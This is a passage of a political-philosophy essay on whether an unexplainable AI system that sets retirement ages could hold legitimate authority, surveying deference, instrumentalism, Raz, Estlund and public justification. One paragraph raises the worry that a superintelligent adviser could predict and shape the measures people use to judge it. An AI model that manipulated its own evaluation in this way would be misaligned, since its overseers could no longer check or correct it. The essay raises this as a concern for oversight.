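| | Poverty | Jobs | Total if poverty counts for 0.6 and jobs for 0.4 | Total if poverty counts for 0.4 and jobs for 0.6 |
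|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 10 | 2 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Policy Y | 4 | 9 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

With the first set of weights, X wins by 6.8 to 6.0. With the weights reversed, Y wins by 7.0 to 5.2. The policies tie when poverty has a weight of about 0.54, so two citizens who care about both aims and differ only slightly over how much each matters can reach opposite conclusions.

A system that always recommended policies like X would have a perfect record in the eyes of people who care most about poverty. People who care most about jobs would say that it had been wrong every time. Reliability is always reliability at something. It is probably true that citizens share the aim of reducing old-age poverty, but the argument from the record needs them to agree on how much of everything else to give up for it, and they do not. (Who should settle the weights is a separate question, about procedure.)

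Sometimes the weights do not matter. If a third policy scored 10 on poverty and 9 on jobs, it would beat X, and it would match Y on jobs while doing far better than Y on poverty, so anyone who cared about both aims would prefer it. A reliable system that found such policies would give everyone a reason to listen to it. The pension schedule is not such a policy, because it leaves the tram drivers worse off.

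Somebody also has to decide how to measure each aim. In a country with ten million pensioners, the ministry could cut the pensioner poverty rate from 12% to 9% by raising 300,000 of them from just below the poverty line to just above it. Their lives would hardly change, and the poorest would get nothing. A system that aims only to lower the rate might well recommend this, because it is cheap. Critics could notice this and ask the ministry to measure how far below the line people fall.

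Rost argues that with a superintelligent adviser, people might lose this ability to correct their measures. To judge the adviser independently, they need measures that capture what they value. Checking this requires understanding how policies affect what they value, which the adviser understands better than anyone else. They would therefore have to ask the adviser whether their test of it was a good one. The adviser might also be able to predict how they would judge it and influence the measures in advance.

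Rost's regress is a serious problem for any defence of AI government that relies on results, but it probably ends at things people can judge for themselves. A retired tram driver can tell without an expert that her back hurts or that her pension runs out a week before the end of the month. If many people have the same complaint while the official figures improve, they have evidence against the figures. The regress is harder to stop when the harm is slow or thinly spread. If the schedule gradually discouraged young people from training for skilled trades, perhaps nobody would connect the shortage of electricians in 2050 with a pension reform in 2027.

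The present pension system is also much less capable than the adviser Rost has in mind. Rost accepts that people routinely evaluate central banks, even though their decisions change the economy in which they are judged. Outside economists can evaluate the pension system in a similar way, as long as they know enough about poverty and work to question its measures.

### How far officials should defer

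Officials who have good evidence that a system is reliable must still decide what to do when they disagree with it. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) examines the view that they should set their own reasons aside and adopt the system's answer. The main argument for this view is that giving their own judgment some weight lowers accuracy. Suppose a pensions official is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions, the system is right about 90%, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 cases they will disagree about 34 times, and the system will be right in about 27 of those. The official will be right about 90 times if she always follows the system, but only about 80 times if she follows her own judgment in a random half of the disagreements.

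She could do better than 90 if she could tell which seven disagreements she was right about. Lange rejects complete deference partly because people can sometimes tell when they are right. An expert source may have missed something that a less expert person knows, and users may assume from a system's impressive statistics that it has already considered everything. Someone who discards her own reasons in favor of an unexplained answer also has no reasons left to help her notice a mistake.

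Lange therefore proposes that people defer to a reliable system by default but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same mistakes.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees with it.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

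Lange presents this as weighing a system's answer alongside one's own reasons, but it is closer to full deference, since the user simply defers in all other situations. It still describes fairly well what hurricane specialists do when they compare several models and look at fresh data from aircraft. It is less useful for the pension schedule. Retirement ages for 40 separate occupations are new, so the minister should withhold deference under the first condition alone. She would also struggle to apply the fourth condition, because an official who knows something about tram brakes cannot tell whether the system has already taken it into account. At best she could add the information and see whether the recommended age changes. Lange thinks few current systems deserve deference by default, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

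All of this concerns what officials should believe. The tram driver might agree that the minister was right to believe the poverty forecast and still deny that the forecast gave anyone a reason to make her work longer. Lazar imagines someone who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. He thinks this person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. A proven record would rule out luck, but it would not show the person why the choices were right, and reliability alone does not give anyone the right to decide.

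A reliable system also does not guarantee reliable decisions. Buijsman describes an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with help from an AI system that was 86% accurate, largely because they kept their first answer in 72% of disagreements. In another experiment, a system's stated accuracy had little effect on how often people agreed with it. They agreed 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

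Other people defer too much. In a study with reasoning puzzles, participants who saw only a chatbot's answers relied on it just as heavily after its accuracy dropped. Most of these participants were doing short tasks for researchers, so the results may not apply to officials who use one system for years. But the professional recruiters did worse with a more accurate system, which suggests that experience does not fully protect people from deferring too much. The ministry should therefore publish the record of its decisions, including those in which officials overruled the system, and not just the system's test scores.

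Buijsman concedes that if an unexplained system still leads to better results, no one can object to it on the basis of results. He suggests using such systems where people can still explain the decisions that matter. One hospital system, for example, suggests tests that would help doctors find out whether a patient has sepsis, rather than making the diagnosis itself. At a health insurer, an AI system pays straightforward claims automatically and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. The system therefore only approves claims, which gives customers nothing to contest, and anyone whose claim is rejected can ask an employee why.

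A pensions ministry could handle applications for early retirement in the same way. The system would approve roofers whose medical records left little doubt that they qualified, and officials would decide the other cases and explain any refusals. If regular audits showed that the system seldom approved the wrong people, taxpayers might have enough reason to accept its approvals. Those audits would not help the minister justify the schedule to the tram drivers, whom it burdens.

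## Whether better results give a right to decide

Suppose the pension system has set retirement ages in 20 countries for 40 years, and everyone knows that those countries have less old-age poverty, fewer worn-out workers and fairer pensions than countries whose parliaments set the ages themselves. Still, nobody can explain any particular schedule. No real ministry will have evidence this good, but it would answer most of the tram drivers' complaints. A tram driver could then accept that the system sets retirement ages better than she or parliament would, and still ask why that entitles anyone to make her work two more years.

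### Instrumentalism and the duty to help

Instrumentalism is the view that institutions are legitimate because of the results they produce. Arneson (2003), in *Debate: Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy*, applied it to democracy. He argued that when a democratic government is legitimate, it is because over time it produces better consequences for people than any feasible alternative. On this view, the reason to give people votes is also that doing so produces good results.

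Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, points out that instrumentalists always compare a regime with its alternatives. Someone who wanted to replace Canada's democracy would only have to show that the new regime would do slightly better than anything else Canada could adopt, even if it would not govern well. Instrumentalists may also count any result that matters morally, including how fairly a society spreads its burdens and whether its members treat one another as equals. So the tram drivers cannot object that an instrumentalist would look only at the poverty rate, because any unfairness in making them work longer also counts as a result. On this view, however, understanding matters only for its effects, such as helping officials catch mistakes or making people readier to pay their contributions, and a country that got the same results without it would be no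 less legitimate.

Arneson defends rule by the competent with two examples of emergencies. In one, five people share a rope on a dangerous mountain, and the three who are experienced use their greater strength to take over the choice of route. Arneson sides with the three. He does not rely on paternalism, because a bad route would endanger everybody on the rope. He reaches the same verdict when the worst outcome is a few broken bones.

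In Arneson's other example, a boat full of refugees sinks off a beach, and only a few of the sunbathers have lifeguard training. Everyone on the beach has a duty to help, and comforting other sunbathers or praying doesn't fulfil it. Since only the trained lifeguards can organise an effective rescue, Arneson thinks the duty to help becomes a duty to obey them.

The pension schedule resembles the beach case in some ways. Most people would agree that workers have some duty to keep the old out of poverty, but no tram driver can do that alone or work out her own fair share. If only the system can work out the shares, just as only the trained lifeguard knows where the rope should go, her duty to the old may become a duty to retire at the scheduled time. A sunbather who holds the rope where the lifeguard tells her to doesn't need to know why it goes there. Arneson limits the duty to what people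 can do without unreasonable sacrifice, and two years of work is a far greater sacrifice than an hour in the water, but governments routinely impose large burdens through taxes.

### Why better experts may not mean better results

Arneson nonetheless supports democracy and denies that expertise gives anyone a right to rule. He discusses the argument, which the philosopher David Copp formulated without endorsing, that only people who know the most important political truths have a claim to share in ruling. Arneson replies that experts might make better laws and still produce worse results overall, because having a vote may make people more public-spirited and readier to cooperate. A democracy could therefore have "worse laws and better lives". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy gives related arguments. John Stuart Mill thought that democracy forces rulers to consider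 more people's interests and improves citizens' characters, and the economist Amartya Sen observed that no independent democracy with a fairly free press has ever had a substantial famine.

On this view, the power to decide should go wherever it does the most good, and neither the experts nor the tram drivers have a right to it. The ministry has to count all the effects of using the system, not just the quality of the schedules.

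Arneson also points out that the right experts are hard to identify. A test could pick out people who know a lot about public affairs and reason well about means and ends, but such people can serve bad aims as easily as good ones. Nobody knows how to build a neutral test for skill at recognising justice. The alternative is to give power to people who hold a particular theory of justice, and Arneson imagines a party that rules without elections but otherwise follows Rawls's principles. The ministry could similarly instruct its system to apply those principles. Citizens who held another theory would then live under Rawls's because the ministry was confident in it.

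This makes the assumption about the 20 countries more questionable than it looked. Researchers could establish that those countries had less poverty, but it is much harder to see how they could have shown, to everyone's satisfaction, that the pensions were fairer.

### Raz's service conception

Arneson's argument mainly concerns which form of government a country should have. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an account of why an individual should obey. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), describes the problem as how anyone could be justified in subjecting her will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that legitimate authorities serve the people they direct. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, explains its main parts:

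- **Normal justification thesis:** an authority is legitimate only if people comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by acting on those reasons directly.
- **Independence condition:** the matter must be one on which it is more important to comply with those reasons than to decide for oneself.
- **Pre-emption thesis:** a legitimate directive replaces people's own reasons on the matter instead of joining them as one more reason.

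Placani gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. A member may see nothing wrong with slides, and she can know what the rule requires without knowing what is good about doing it. Raz calls this the opaqueness of rules. The ban still binds her if members run the club better by following the board than by each using their own judgement. She does not have to reconstruct the board's reasoning, and she should not reopen the question each time she wants to use a slide. Raz compares such a rule to a court's verdict, which settles a dispute so that the parties cannot keep arguing it.

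A tram driver also has reasons that apply to her whatever the ministry says, including her duty to old people and other workers' claims to fair treatment. If the workers in each occupation chose their own retirement age, most would probably be a little generous to themselves. She may therefore act on these reasons better by following the schedule than by relying on her own judgment, and if so, she should not treat the schedule as one opinion to weigh against her own. Like Arneson, Raz does not require her to understand the reasoning behind it.

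Raz's dependence thesis holds that directives should mainly reflect reasons that apply to the people who must obey them. If the system made tram drivers work longer because many of them are immigrants, who seldom appeal, it would violate the thesis without anyone being able to tell.

Raz also holds that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. The record of the 20 countries helps, but it covers whole countries, and a tram driver needs to know whether obeying helps her, in particular, do what she has most reason to do. Placani doubts that people can usually establish this. Their evidence may justify treating an authority as legitimate without justifying the belief that it is, and what a person has most reason to do may be too vague to measure.

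Raz's independence condition is the part of his account that could most directly protect a decision from a superior adviser. Few people would let the state choose their spouses, even if it chose well. Retirement ages are different, because a pension scheme cannot let everyone set their own. But some matters might be more important for a people to settle together than to settle correctly, and what workers owe the old could well be one. This would extend Raz's view, since he framed the condition for individuals. Placani adds that the value of getting things right and the value of deciding for oneself may be impossible to compare, in which case the condition would not settle who should decide.

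Critics' more basic complaint is that, under the normal justification thesis, the tram drivers might have to obey a neighbouring country's pensions ministry if it understood their situation better than their own ministry did, which seems absurd. Raz acknowledges the common objection that legitimate political authority requires a special bond between rulers and ruled, and considers whether consent or membership of a community could create that bond. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that the thesis does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate.

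### Estlund's objection to rule by those who know most

Two familiar defences of democracy do not work against the imagined pension system. Rost describes the political scientist Robert Dahl's argument that no group of guardians could have the knowledge and virtue needed to rule, and the political theorist Hélène Landemore's argument that diverse groups deliberate better than individual experts. Both arguments give reasons to doubt that any expert is better, but here the system is assumed to be better.

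Estlund's objection does not depend on it. He constructed an argument for epistocracy, or rule by those who know most, in order to resist it. Danaher states it roughly as follows:

1. Some political outcomes are correct whatever procedure produces them, and we should judge the legitimacy of procedures against those outcomes.
2. In any society, some people know better than others what those outcomes are.
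3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the power to decide.
4. So decision-making is more likely to be legitimate when power belongs to those who know most.

Danaher notes, following the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, that the people who know most need not be a permanent elite. They might know best about one subject for a few years. A system that sets only retirement ages could fill the same role.

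Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, accepts that some decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others which ones those are. He denies that this knowledge gives them a right to rule, and calls the inference the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs another source, and expertise alone is not enough.

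Estlund's alternative is the qualified acceptability requirement, which says that a justification of political power must be acceptable from every qualified point of view. People who think their race should rule others are disqualified, so their objections don't count. A qualified point of view can still be mistaken, so Estlund, like Rawls, denies that a religion's truth would be enough to justify imposing it, even on an atheist who was wrong to reject it. But Estlund also points out, in discussing the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, that if power must rest on a basis beyond reasonable objection, and people reasonably disagree about everything, then no political authority is legitimate.

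If everyone knew that the pension system was better, nobody would be in the atheist's position, and this requirement would no longer bar the system from deciding. With forty years of figures, everyone might well know that it was better on poverty, but not that it was fairer. A tram driver who cares more about equal treatment than about poverty could study all 20 countries and conclude that their pensions were unjust. Her point of view is surely a qualified one, so the requirement would still bar the system from deciding who should work longer.

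### Hidden bias in experts and machines

Estlund also worries about bias in any group proposed as experts. Educated people may come disproportionately from certain classes or ethnic groups, and their shared biases could cancel the benefits of their education. A government could correct for the biases it knew about, but he thinks citizens can reasonably suspect, without proof, that others remain.

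Much of this worry also applies to machines. The pension system learned from records that people made, and if past officials listened most to unions with good lawyers, its schedules may favour those unions' members. The system is easier to test than a committee, because officials can change the ethnic make-up of an occupation in the data 10,000 times and see whether the occupation's retirement age changes. But they can only test for biases they have thought of, and Estlund is concerned with the ones nobody has thought of. A single system will also repeat its bias everywhere, while committee members' biases may partly offset one another.

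Better overall results would not be enough to establish a right to decide, because a schedule could be the best available on average and still burden the same group unfairly every year.

### Incompetent voters and unequal citizens

The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy in *Against Democracy* (2016) by comparing voters to jurors. A defendant has no right to the cleverest possible jury, but he can complain if the jurors who convicted him ignored the evidence. Brennan thinks citizens can likewise complain about the power of ignorant voters, whose choices affect everyone. Rost summarises his conclusion as the claim that voters' proven incompetence justifies restricting their participation. Brennan avoids the expert/boss fallacy because he needs to claim only that incompetent people have no right to be boss, not that knowledge makes anyone boss.

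A parliament that rejected the system's forecasts because its members disliked computers would be open to this complaint, but the minister might be too. If she signs the nine ages she cannot defend, she resembles a juror who votes to convict because a machine with an excellent record indicates guilt. The juror is competent if competence means reaching the right verdict, but not if it means handling the evidence properly. Brennan's comparison seems to depend partly on the second meaning, since people would condemn a jury that ignored the evidence even if its verdict happened to be right.

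Rost notes that the philosopher Daniel Viehoff rejects the political authority of experts without doubting their expertise. His argument is about equality. Friends who treat each other as equals do not let the more powerful one settle what they will do together. Citizens can have a similar relationship if they obey decisions they reached through a procedure that gave each of them an equal say. If an educated minority makes the decisions instead, the others are its subordinates, however good the decisions are.

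Viehoff's reply works well against rule by professors, but less clearly against rule by a machine. The philosopher Niko Kolodny also bases democracy on social equality, and Arneson observes that on Kolodny's view citizens need equal influence, not necessarily any influence. If a random process that nobody controlled made all the decisions, no citizen would rank above another, and the same seems true of an AI system that nobody controlled. Real systems have owners, engineers and ministers, who have far more influence over them than tram drivers do. The egalitarian objection still applies to those people, but it doesn't explain what would be wrong with everyone being equally powerless.

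Lazar argues that a person who lives by horoscopes is less self-determining for deliberately relying on something mysterious, even if they happen to prosper. He extends the point to communities. If citizens have no idea why officials make decisions in their name, they cannot endorse the reasons, and the community is to that extent not governing itself. Lazar does not claim that people must understand everything to be self-determining.

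To make the comparison with the pension system fair, suppose the horoscope reader's astrologer were reliable, and her choices of job, home and husband always turned out well. Many people would still feel that she was missing something, but few would say that she was doing anything wrong, and she could stop whenever she liked. The example shows that acting without understanding has a drawback, but not that the drawback always outweighs the benefits. The drawback is greater for a tram driver, because she cannot stop following the schedule.

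### Mixed views and emergencies

Results must matter to some extent. Estlund points out that if fairness were all that mattered in democracy, the country could toss a coin between candidates. Everyone would have an equal chance of affecting the outcome, because no one could affect it. People reject this method because they expect voters to choose better than a coin.

In his own theory, epistemic proceduralism, laws get their authority from a procedure that is acceptable to all qualified points of view and tends to make better decisions than chance. A mistaken law can then be binding, as a jury's mistaken verdict is. Parliament could therefore reject the system's schedule, adopt a somewhat worse one and still act legitimately. A pure instrumentalist could agree only if leaving parliament free to make such mistakes produced better results in the long run.

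Lazar allows that a sufficiently good end can justify power that people would otherwise have reason to resist, but only if there is no less objectionable way to achieve something of comparable value. Even then, he thinks, a moral residue remains. (He also says that people have good reason to overthrow a wise and kind dictator simply because he is a dictator.)

A less objectionable option is for the ministry to replace the nine unexplained ages and accept a poverty rate of perhaps 10% instead of 9%. In a country with ten million pensioners, that would leave 100,000 more of them poor. The main weakness of mixed views is that they provide no measure of how much poverty is worth accepting for the sake of understandable reasons. It seems reasonable for a democracy to accept one more percentage point. If the only defensible schedule left 20% of pensioners poor, adopting it would be much harder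 to justify.

The instrumental case is strongest in emergencies. Zsolt Kapelner, who argues that democracy has value apart from its results, accepts that emergencies may outweigh that value. Suppose the state pension fund will run out of money on Friday night, and the system recommends freezing certain payments within the hour. It would be foolish to insist on a public hearing first. Officials who act in an emergency can normally explain themselves afterwards. But if the system is incomprehensible, they will still be unable to explain on Monday why it chose those payments, so allowing them to delay giving reasons would exempt them permanently.

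The Romans tried to keep emergency power temporary. Rost recounts that the Senate could appoint a dictator for at most six months, to preserve the constitution and not to change it. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in 16 days and resigned. Such arrangements worked partly because the dictator belonged to a community that could punish him for clinging to power. Rost cites the political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, who found that arrangements of this type tend to have stronger mechanisms for granting emergency power than for taking it back.

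Arneson anticipates the objection that emergencies end. He imagines a mountain so tall that the descent takes a lifetime, and thinks the case for letting the three experienced climbers decide is no weaker. But over a lifetime they would decide much more than the route, including who carried the tent and who ate first, and mountaineering experience does not qualify anyone to make those decisions. A pension schedule is also permanent, and much of it concerns how burdens should be shared.

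### If nobody can check the results again

Suppose that after the 40 good years, the economy changes so much that only the system can tell whether its schedules still work. The instrumentalist defence, which Rost calls the strongest case for AI government, would then have lost the independent check on results that Rost thinks it needs.

If legitimacy depends on actual results, the system could lose its legitimacy between 2090 and 2091 without anyone being able to notice. Citizens could not know whether the ministry was still entitled to impose the schedule, and no event could give them a reason to stop obeying.

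Arneson sometimes refers instead to the results one can expect. On that version, the old record still counts, but for less as time passes. Suppose the system has a 1% chance each year of starting to do more harm than good, and that it never recovers. The chance that it has failed by the end of 50 years is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. If officials could check it every five years and replace it with an equally good system when necessary, the chance that it was failing at any given moment would never exceed about 5%.

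Raz holds that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. On his view, by contrast, the system would lose its authority once people could no longer reliably judge its legitimacy, even if its schedules were still excellent.

An instrumentalist who doesn't want to keep following the system because of an increasingly outdated record has a good reason to pay for checks while they are still possible. The ministry would need economists who could design a pension schedule without the system, and those economists would need practice. It might therefore be worth using the officials' own nine retirement ages even if they are slightly worse than the system's, because people who never set a retirement age will eventually be unable to recognise a bad one.

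## Whether procedure and authorisation can replace understanding

Knowing best what a tram driver's retirement age should be does not give anyone the right to set it, but a democracy can. Suppose the country holds a referendum on whether the pension system should set retirement ages. The ballot paper states that nobody can follow the system's reasoning. The proposal gives the system two fixed aims, to bring old-age poverty below 10% and to require nobody to work past 70, and lets parliament end the arrangement at any time by a simple majority. Sixty per cent of voters approve.

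These citizens have knowingly authorised the use of the advice, set its aims and kept the power to withdraw it. A proceduralist, who thinks that a decision's legitimacy depends on who makes it and how, might say that this is enough. The system's authority would come from the vote and not from its expertise, so the arrangement avoids Estlund's expert/boss fallacy. The tram driver may wish she knew why she must work two years longer than a bus driver, but she had the same vote as everyone else on whether to accept such decisions without knowing the reasons.

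### Why authorisation must be public

Lazar also thinks that the right to govern comes from democratic authorisation, but he denies that citizens can authorise power they have no way of checking. His argument has four steps:

1. Power to govern needs procedural legitimacy (officials use it properly) and proper authority (the right people hold it).
2. It has neither unless the people who authorise it can determine that it has both.
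3. They can determine this only if those in power can explain their decisions in terms that a reasonably competent citizen can use.
4. So a government that exercises such power through computer systems must be able to explain the decisions it makes with them.

Procedural legitimacy requires that the law limit in advance what officials may do, that officials follow clear and consistent rules, and that citizens can afterwards challenge the decision and replace the people who made it. Lazar's publicity requirement applies most obviously to the last of these, because citizens cannot punish a breach they cannot detect.

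On authority, he compares authorisation with consent. Consent carries little moral weight if the person giving it doesn't know what she is agreeing to. Other people need some sign that it was given, as when a neighbour sees a stranger driving off in your car and wonders whether you lent it. And since people can withdraw consent, everyone needs to know whether it is still in force.

Lazar imagines a town that decides to appoint 100 special litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. She is a constable but cannot prove it. Lazar concludes that the town has tried to give her authority over you and failed.

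The example supports only part of the argument. The town could solve the problem by publishing 100 names. The constables would then have their authority, even though nobody could say why the computer had picked one resident and not her neighbour, except that the choice was random. The referendum gives the pension system authority in the same way. The example shows that citizens must know who holds power. To show that they must know anything about particular decisions, Lazar needs the other half of his argument, about how people use power. If a constable on the published list fined only immigrants, residents would have to learn something about her decisions to find out.

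The duty he describes is mainly to the political community, which must be able to get an explanation when it asks. Not every decision has to be explained to every person, and sometimes the community's representatives can receive the explanation in private. A defence ministry, for example, should explain its use of AI to the legislators who oversee it, but not to the enemy. This duty is much easier to fulfil than the individual right that Karlan and Kugelberg reject.

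### What officials can explain without opening the model

Officials can also meet much of the requirement without describing a model's inner workings. Lazar lists several things they could explain instead, and most of them apply to the pension system:

- The rules. The schedule is itself a clear rule, since anyone can look up the age for her occupation. Officials would also have to say whether they had adapted pension law to suit the software.
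- The evidence. Officials can publish a description of the data that the system learned from, and citizens can object if it includes, say, workers' browsing histories.
- Like treatment. Officials can test whether an occupation's ethnic make-up affects its retirement age, but Lazar warns that this can miss discrimination, because other data may reveal ethnicity indirectly.
- Robustness. If 1% more back injuries among tram drivers would move their retirement age by three years, nobody should rely on it.
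- The chain of authorisation. A record should lead from each decision back to parliament, through everyone who had a part in it.

That record can reveal power that nobody granted. Many governments protect online platforms from liability for pirated material if the platforms remove it promptly, so the platforms built software to find it. A platform risks more by removing too little than by removing too much, and Lazar argues that the companies have in effect rewritten copyright law without permission. The pension system's developers might do something similar if they had to decide how much poverty reduction would justify treating two occupations differently. Lazar wants such value judgments on the public record so that people can object to them.

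The ministry could supply everything on this list even for the nine ages that its officials cannot defend. But Lazar also wants evidence, where possible, that a system responds to features that matter to the decision, and there is little such evidence for an incomprehensible system. He treats legitimacy and authority as matters of degree, so on his view the ministry's power over tram drivers would be less legitimate than its power over roofers, whose retirement age it can defend, but it might not be wholly illegitimate.

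### Seeing that one is treated as an equal

The political theorists Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari defend a similar requirement on different grounds. They start from the philosopher Thomas Christiano's principle of public equality, which says that institutions must advance everyone's interests equally and that people must be able to see that they do. People need to see this because they disagree about justice, make mistakes and tend to misjudge the interests of those unlike them, so a citizen who is merely told that she is being treated as an equal has little reason to believe it. Someone with normal abilities must be able to confirm it with reasonable effort. This does not require full transparency, so a court may still keep a child's case private.

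For Christiano, parliaments have authority because democracy realises public equality, and agencies and courts have authority mainly because they carry out parliaments' decisions. Beckman and his co-authors conclude that an agency's use of machine learning is legitimate only if it serves the lawmakers' aims, rests on reasons that connect each decision to those aims, and makes those reasons accessible to the people affected.

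They think statistical reasons may fail the second condition. Police may fine a motorist because they measured her speed, but not because she drives a sports car and sports cars are often caught speeding. A program's rating that a defendant is likely to reoffend is a reason of the second kind, because it is based on his resemblance to people who did. It also fails the third condition if nobody can say which resemblances counted. In that respect it is worse than ordinary police profiling, where people can find out what the profile is and object to it.

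This objection is aimed at officials who apply the law to individuals, so it doesn't fit the schedule very well. Laws often treat people as members of groups. It would be wrong to fine a careful driver for owning a sports car, but parliament could tax all sports cars more heavily because they cause more accidents. A retirement age for tram drivers is like the tax. The objection fits better if the ministry also uses the system to decide applications for early retirement and rejects a roofer because he resembles people who exaggerated their injuries. He could fairly reply that the ministry should judge the condition of his own knees.

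Beckman and his co-authors do not ask officials to explain everything. Police officers can't say how they match a driver's face to a licence photograph, so a camera that does the same does not deprive people of a reason they used to have. They conclude that opaque systems are permissible if the decision to introduce them was public and reasoned, and if the bodies that hear appeals do not use them.

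The referendum meets the first condition. The second would help the roofer, because a tribunal could examine his knees and decide his case afresh, but it would do little for a tram driver, because tribunals do not usually rewrite the law they apply.

### Justifying the system as a whole

A government might instead give people the kinds of explanation that computer scientists can produce. In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that the two most popular kinds leave citizens dependent on somebody else.

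Counterfactual explanations describe what would have changed the decision. The ministry could truthfully tell a tram driver that she would retire two years earlier if she became a bus driver. She could act on this, but she still wouldn't know whether the difference is fair. In Pamuk's more serious example, parents learn from a child-protection system that they can keep their child if they move house or get treatment. They gain some power to change the outcome, but they cannot find out why these changes matter and would hardly dare refuse, so the state gains power over how they live.

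Technical transparency means publishing the model's design and estimates of how much each input contributed to its output. Most people can't interpret this material, so they depend on experts who can, and those experts often work for the companies that built the system. Experts also have to decide what counts as bias before they can report whether they found any.

Pamuk proposes a system-level justification, a public account of a whole decision system's aims, trade-offs and distribution of burdens. Officials would have to explain why they chose the target, how well the system pursues it, and who gains and who loses.

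Her best example is the formula that Britain used in 2020 to grade school-leavers after their A-level exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. It combined each school's past results with teachers' rankings of their pupils, so an excellent pupil could be marked down because earlier pupils at her school had done badly. Nearly 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools fared worst. Telling one of these students that a higher ranking would have raised her grade would not have revealed this pattern, but according to Pamuk, the government's account of its aims did. Those aims were to prevent grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant lost their posts.

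Pamuk uses the case against Lazar. The education secretary had authorised the formula, and it followed rules and did not discriminate by age, race, sex or religion, so it seems to pass Lazar's procedural tests. People still condemned it on political grounds, because it favoured private schools yet again. Pamuk reasonably warns against treating legitimacy as a legal checklist. The objection is a little unfair to Lazar, though, because he also wants officials to disclose the value judgments in a system's design, and one such judgment angered the public.

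A system-level justification would let the tram drivers challenge the terms of the reform. Suppose the minister tells parliament that she asked for the lowest possible poverty rate at no extra cost, and that 15 occupations must work longer so that others can stop earlier. The tram drivers still don't know why they are among the 15, but they can now ask why the reform had to cost nothing. They can argue, without understanding the computation, that if the country wants roofers to retire at 62, taxpayers in general could pay for it.

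The A-level case was easier in two ways. People wrote that formula, so critics could trace the unfair grades to its use of schools' past results, whereas nobody can trace the tram drivers' age to any particular choice. The damage was also visible as soon as students opened their results.

### Citizens choose the aims, experts the means

In the referendum, citizens set the aims and the system finds the means. Christiano defended a similar division between citizens and human experts in 2012. *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture* (Ivanković 2015) reports that Christiano thinks citizens are in charge as long as they choose society's basic aims, including the trade-offs between them. They do this mostly by choosing among the packages of aims that parties offer. Few people have time to master economics or law, but citizens can understand their own values.

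Critics doubt that this leaves citizens with enough. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *values only voting* (2017) complains that Christiano limits what voters decide without limiting what governments may do. But his citizens do more than choose aims, because they also judge whether officials have pursued them. Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, describes four safeguards on which he relies to keep experts honest and competent:

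- Solidarity: citizens can trust experts who share their background and political aims.
- Overlapping understanding: an economist explains a policy to an analyst, who explains what she understood to a politician or journalist, who explains it to the public.
- Competition: experts with different politics look for evidence that their rivals ignored.
- Sanctions: experts who are caught being careless or disloyal lose their reputations and their jobs.

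These work less well for the pension system. The chain of explanations has to start with somebody who understands the policy, and here nobody does. Solidarity could extend to the system's developers, but they don't know why it chose these ages either. Competition would still be useful. The ministry could buy a second system from a rival company and investigate wherever the two systems' results differed, though it would not know which was wrong. The developers and the minister would face sanctions if somebody noticed the failure.

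Prijić-Samaržija broadly accepts Christiano's view but adds that citizens need evidence that it is reasonable to rely on the experts, such as evidence of the experts' character, their institutions' reputations or the safeguards themselves. Without such evidence, citizens who obey experts are trusting them blindly, even if the safeguards are reliable. The ministry could offer test results and outside audits as evidence, so this condition is easier for it to meet than Christiano's second safeguard.

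### Betting on the means

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson takes the same division further by replacing the experts with a market. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and speculators would bet on which policies would raise it. A proposal would become law if the betting clearly indicated that it would increase expected welfare.

Suppose parliament defines welfare as a score out of 100 that counts income, health, leisure and inequality. One contract pays £1 for each point the country scores in 2040, but the exchange cancels it and refunds traders if parliament does not adopt the pension schedule. A second contract pays the same, but the exchange cancels it and refunds traders if parliament adopts the schedule. If the first trades at £64 and the second at £61, traders expect the score to be three points higher with the schedule than without it, so the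 schedule becomes law.

Hanson gives some evidence that markets are good at gathering scattered information. Racetrack odds were more accurate than racing experts' predictions, and betting markets forecast Hewlett-Packard's printer sales better than the company did. These bets paid out fairly soon, but traders would have to wait more than a decade for a 2040 contract to pay out.

A market price, like the pension system's advice, comes without reasons. Each trader may have a reason, but nobody has to disclose it, and some traders might be AI systems whose reasoning nobody could follow. Under futarchy, a tram driver who knows of a mistake in the injury data can object by betting against the schedule, and if she is right she will make money and improve the estimate. But her influence depends on how much she can afford to lose. Hanson considers it an advantage that people who bet badly eventually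 run out of money and stop trading. That may be a sensible way to select forecasters, but citizens who object to a law should not lose their say because they have run out of money.

### Whether aims can be fixed apart from means

Christiano and Hanson both require citizens to settle the aims before anyone works out the means. A slight change in how much poverty matters relative to jobs can reverse the choice of policy, so "less poverty" is too vague an instruction. The citizens would have to agree on fairly exact weights for each aim.

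People often discover how much they value something only when they learn what they must give up for it. A tram driver might sincerely vote to bring poverty below 10%, then see the schedule and realise that she would rather have settled for 11% and equal treatment. She hasn't been inconsistent, since nobody had told her that getting below 10% would mean treating people unequally.

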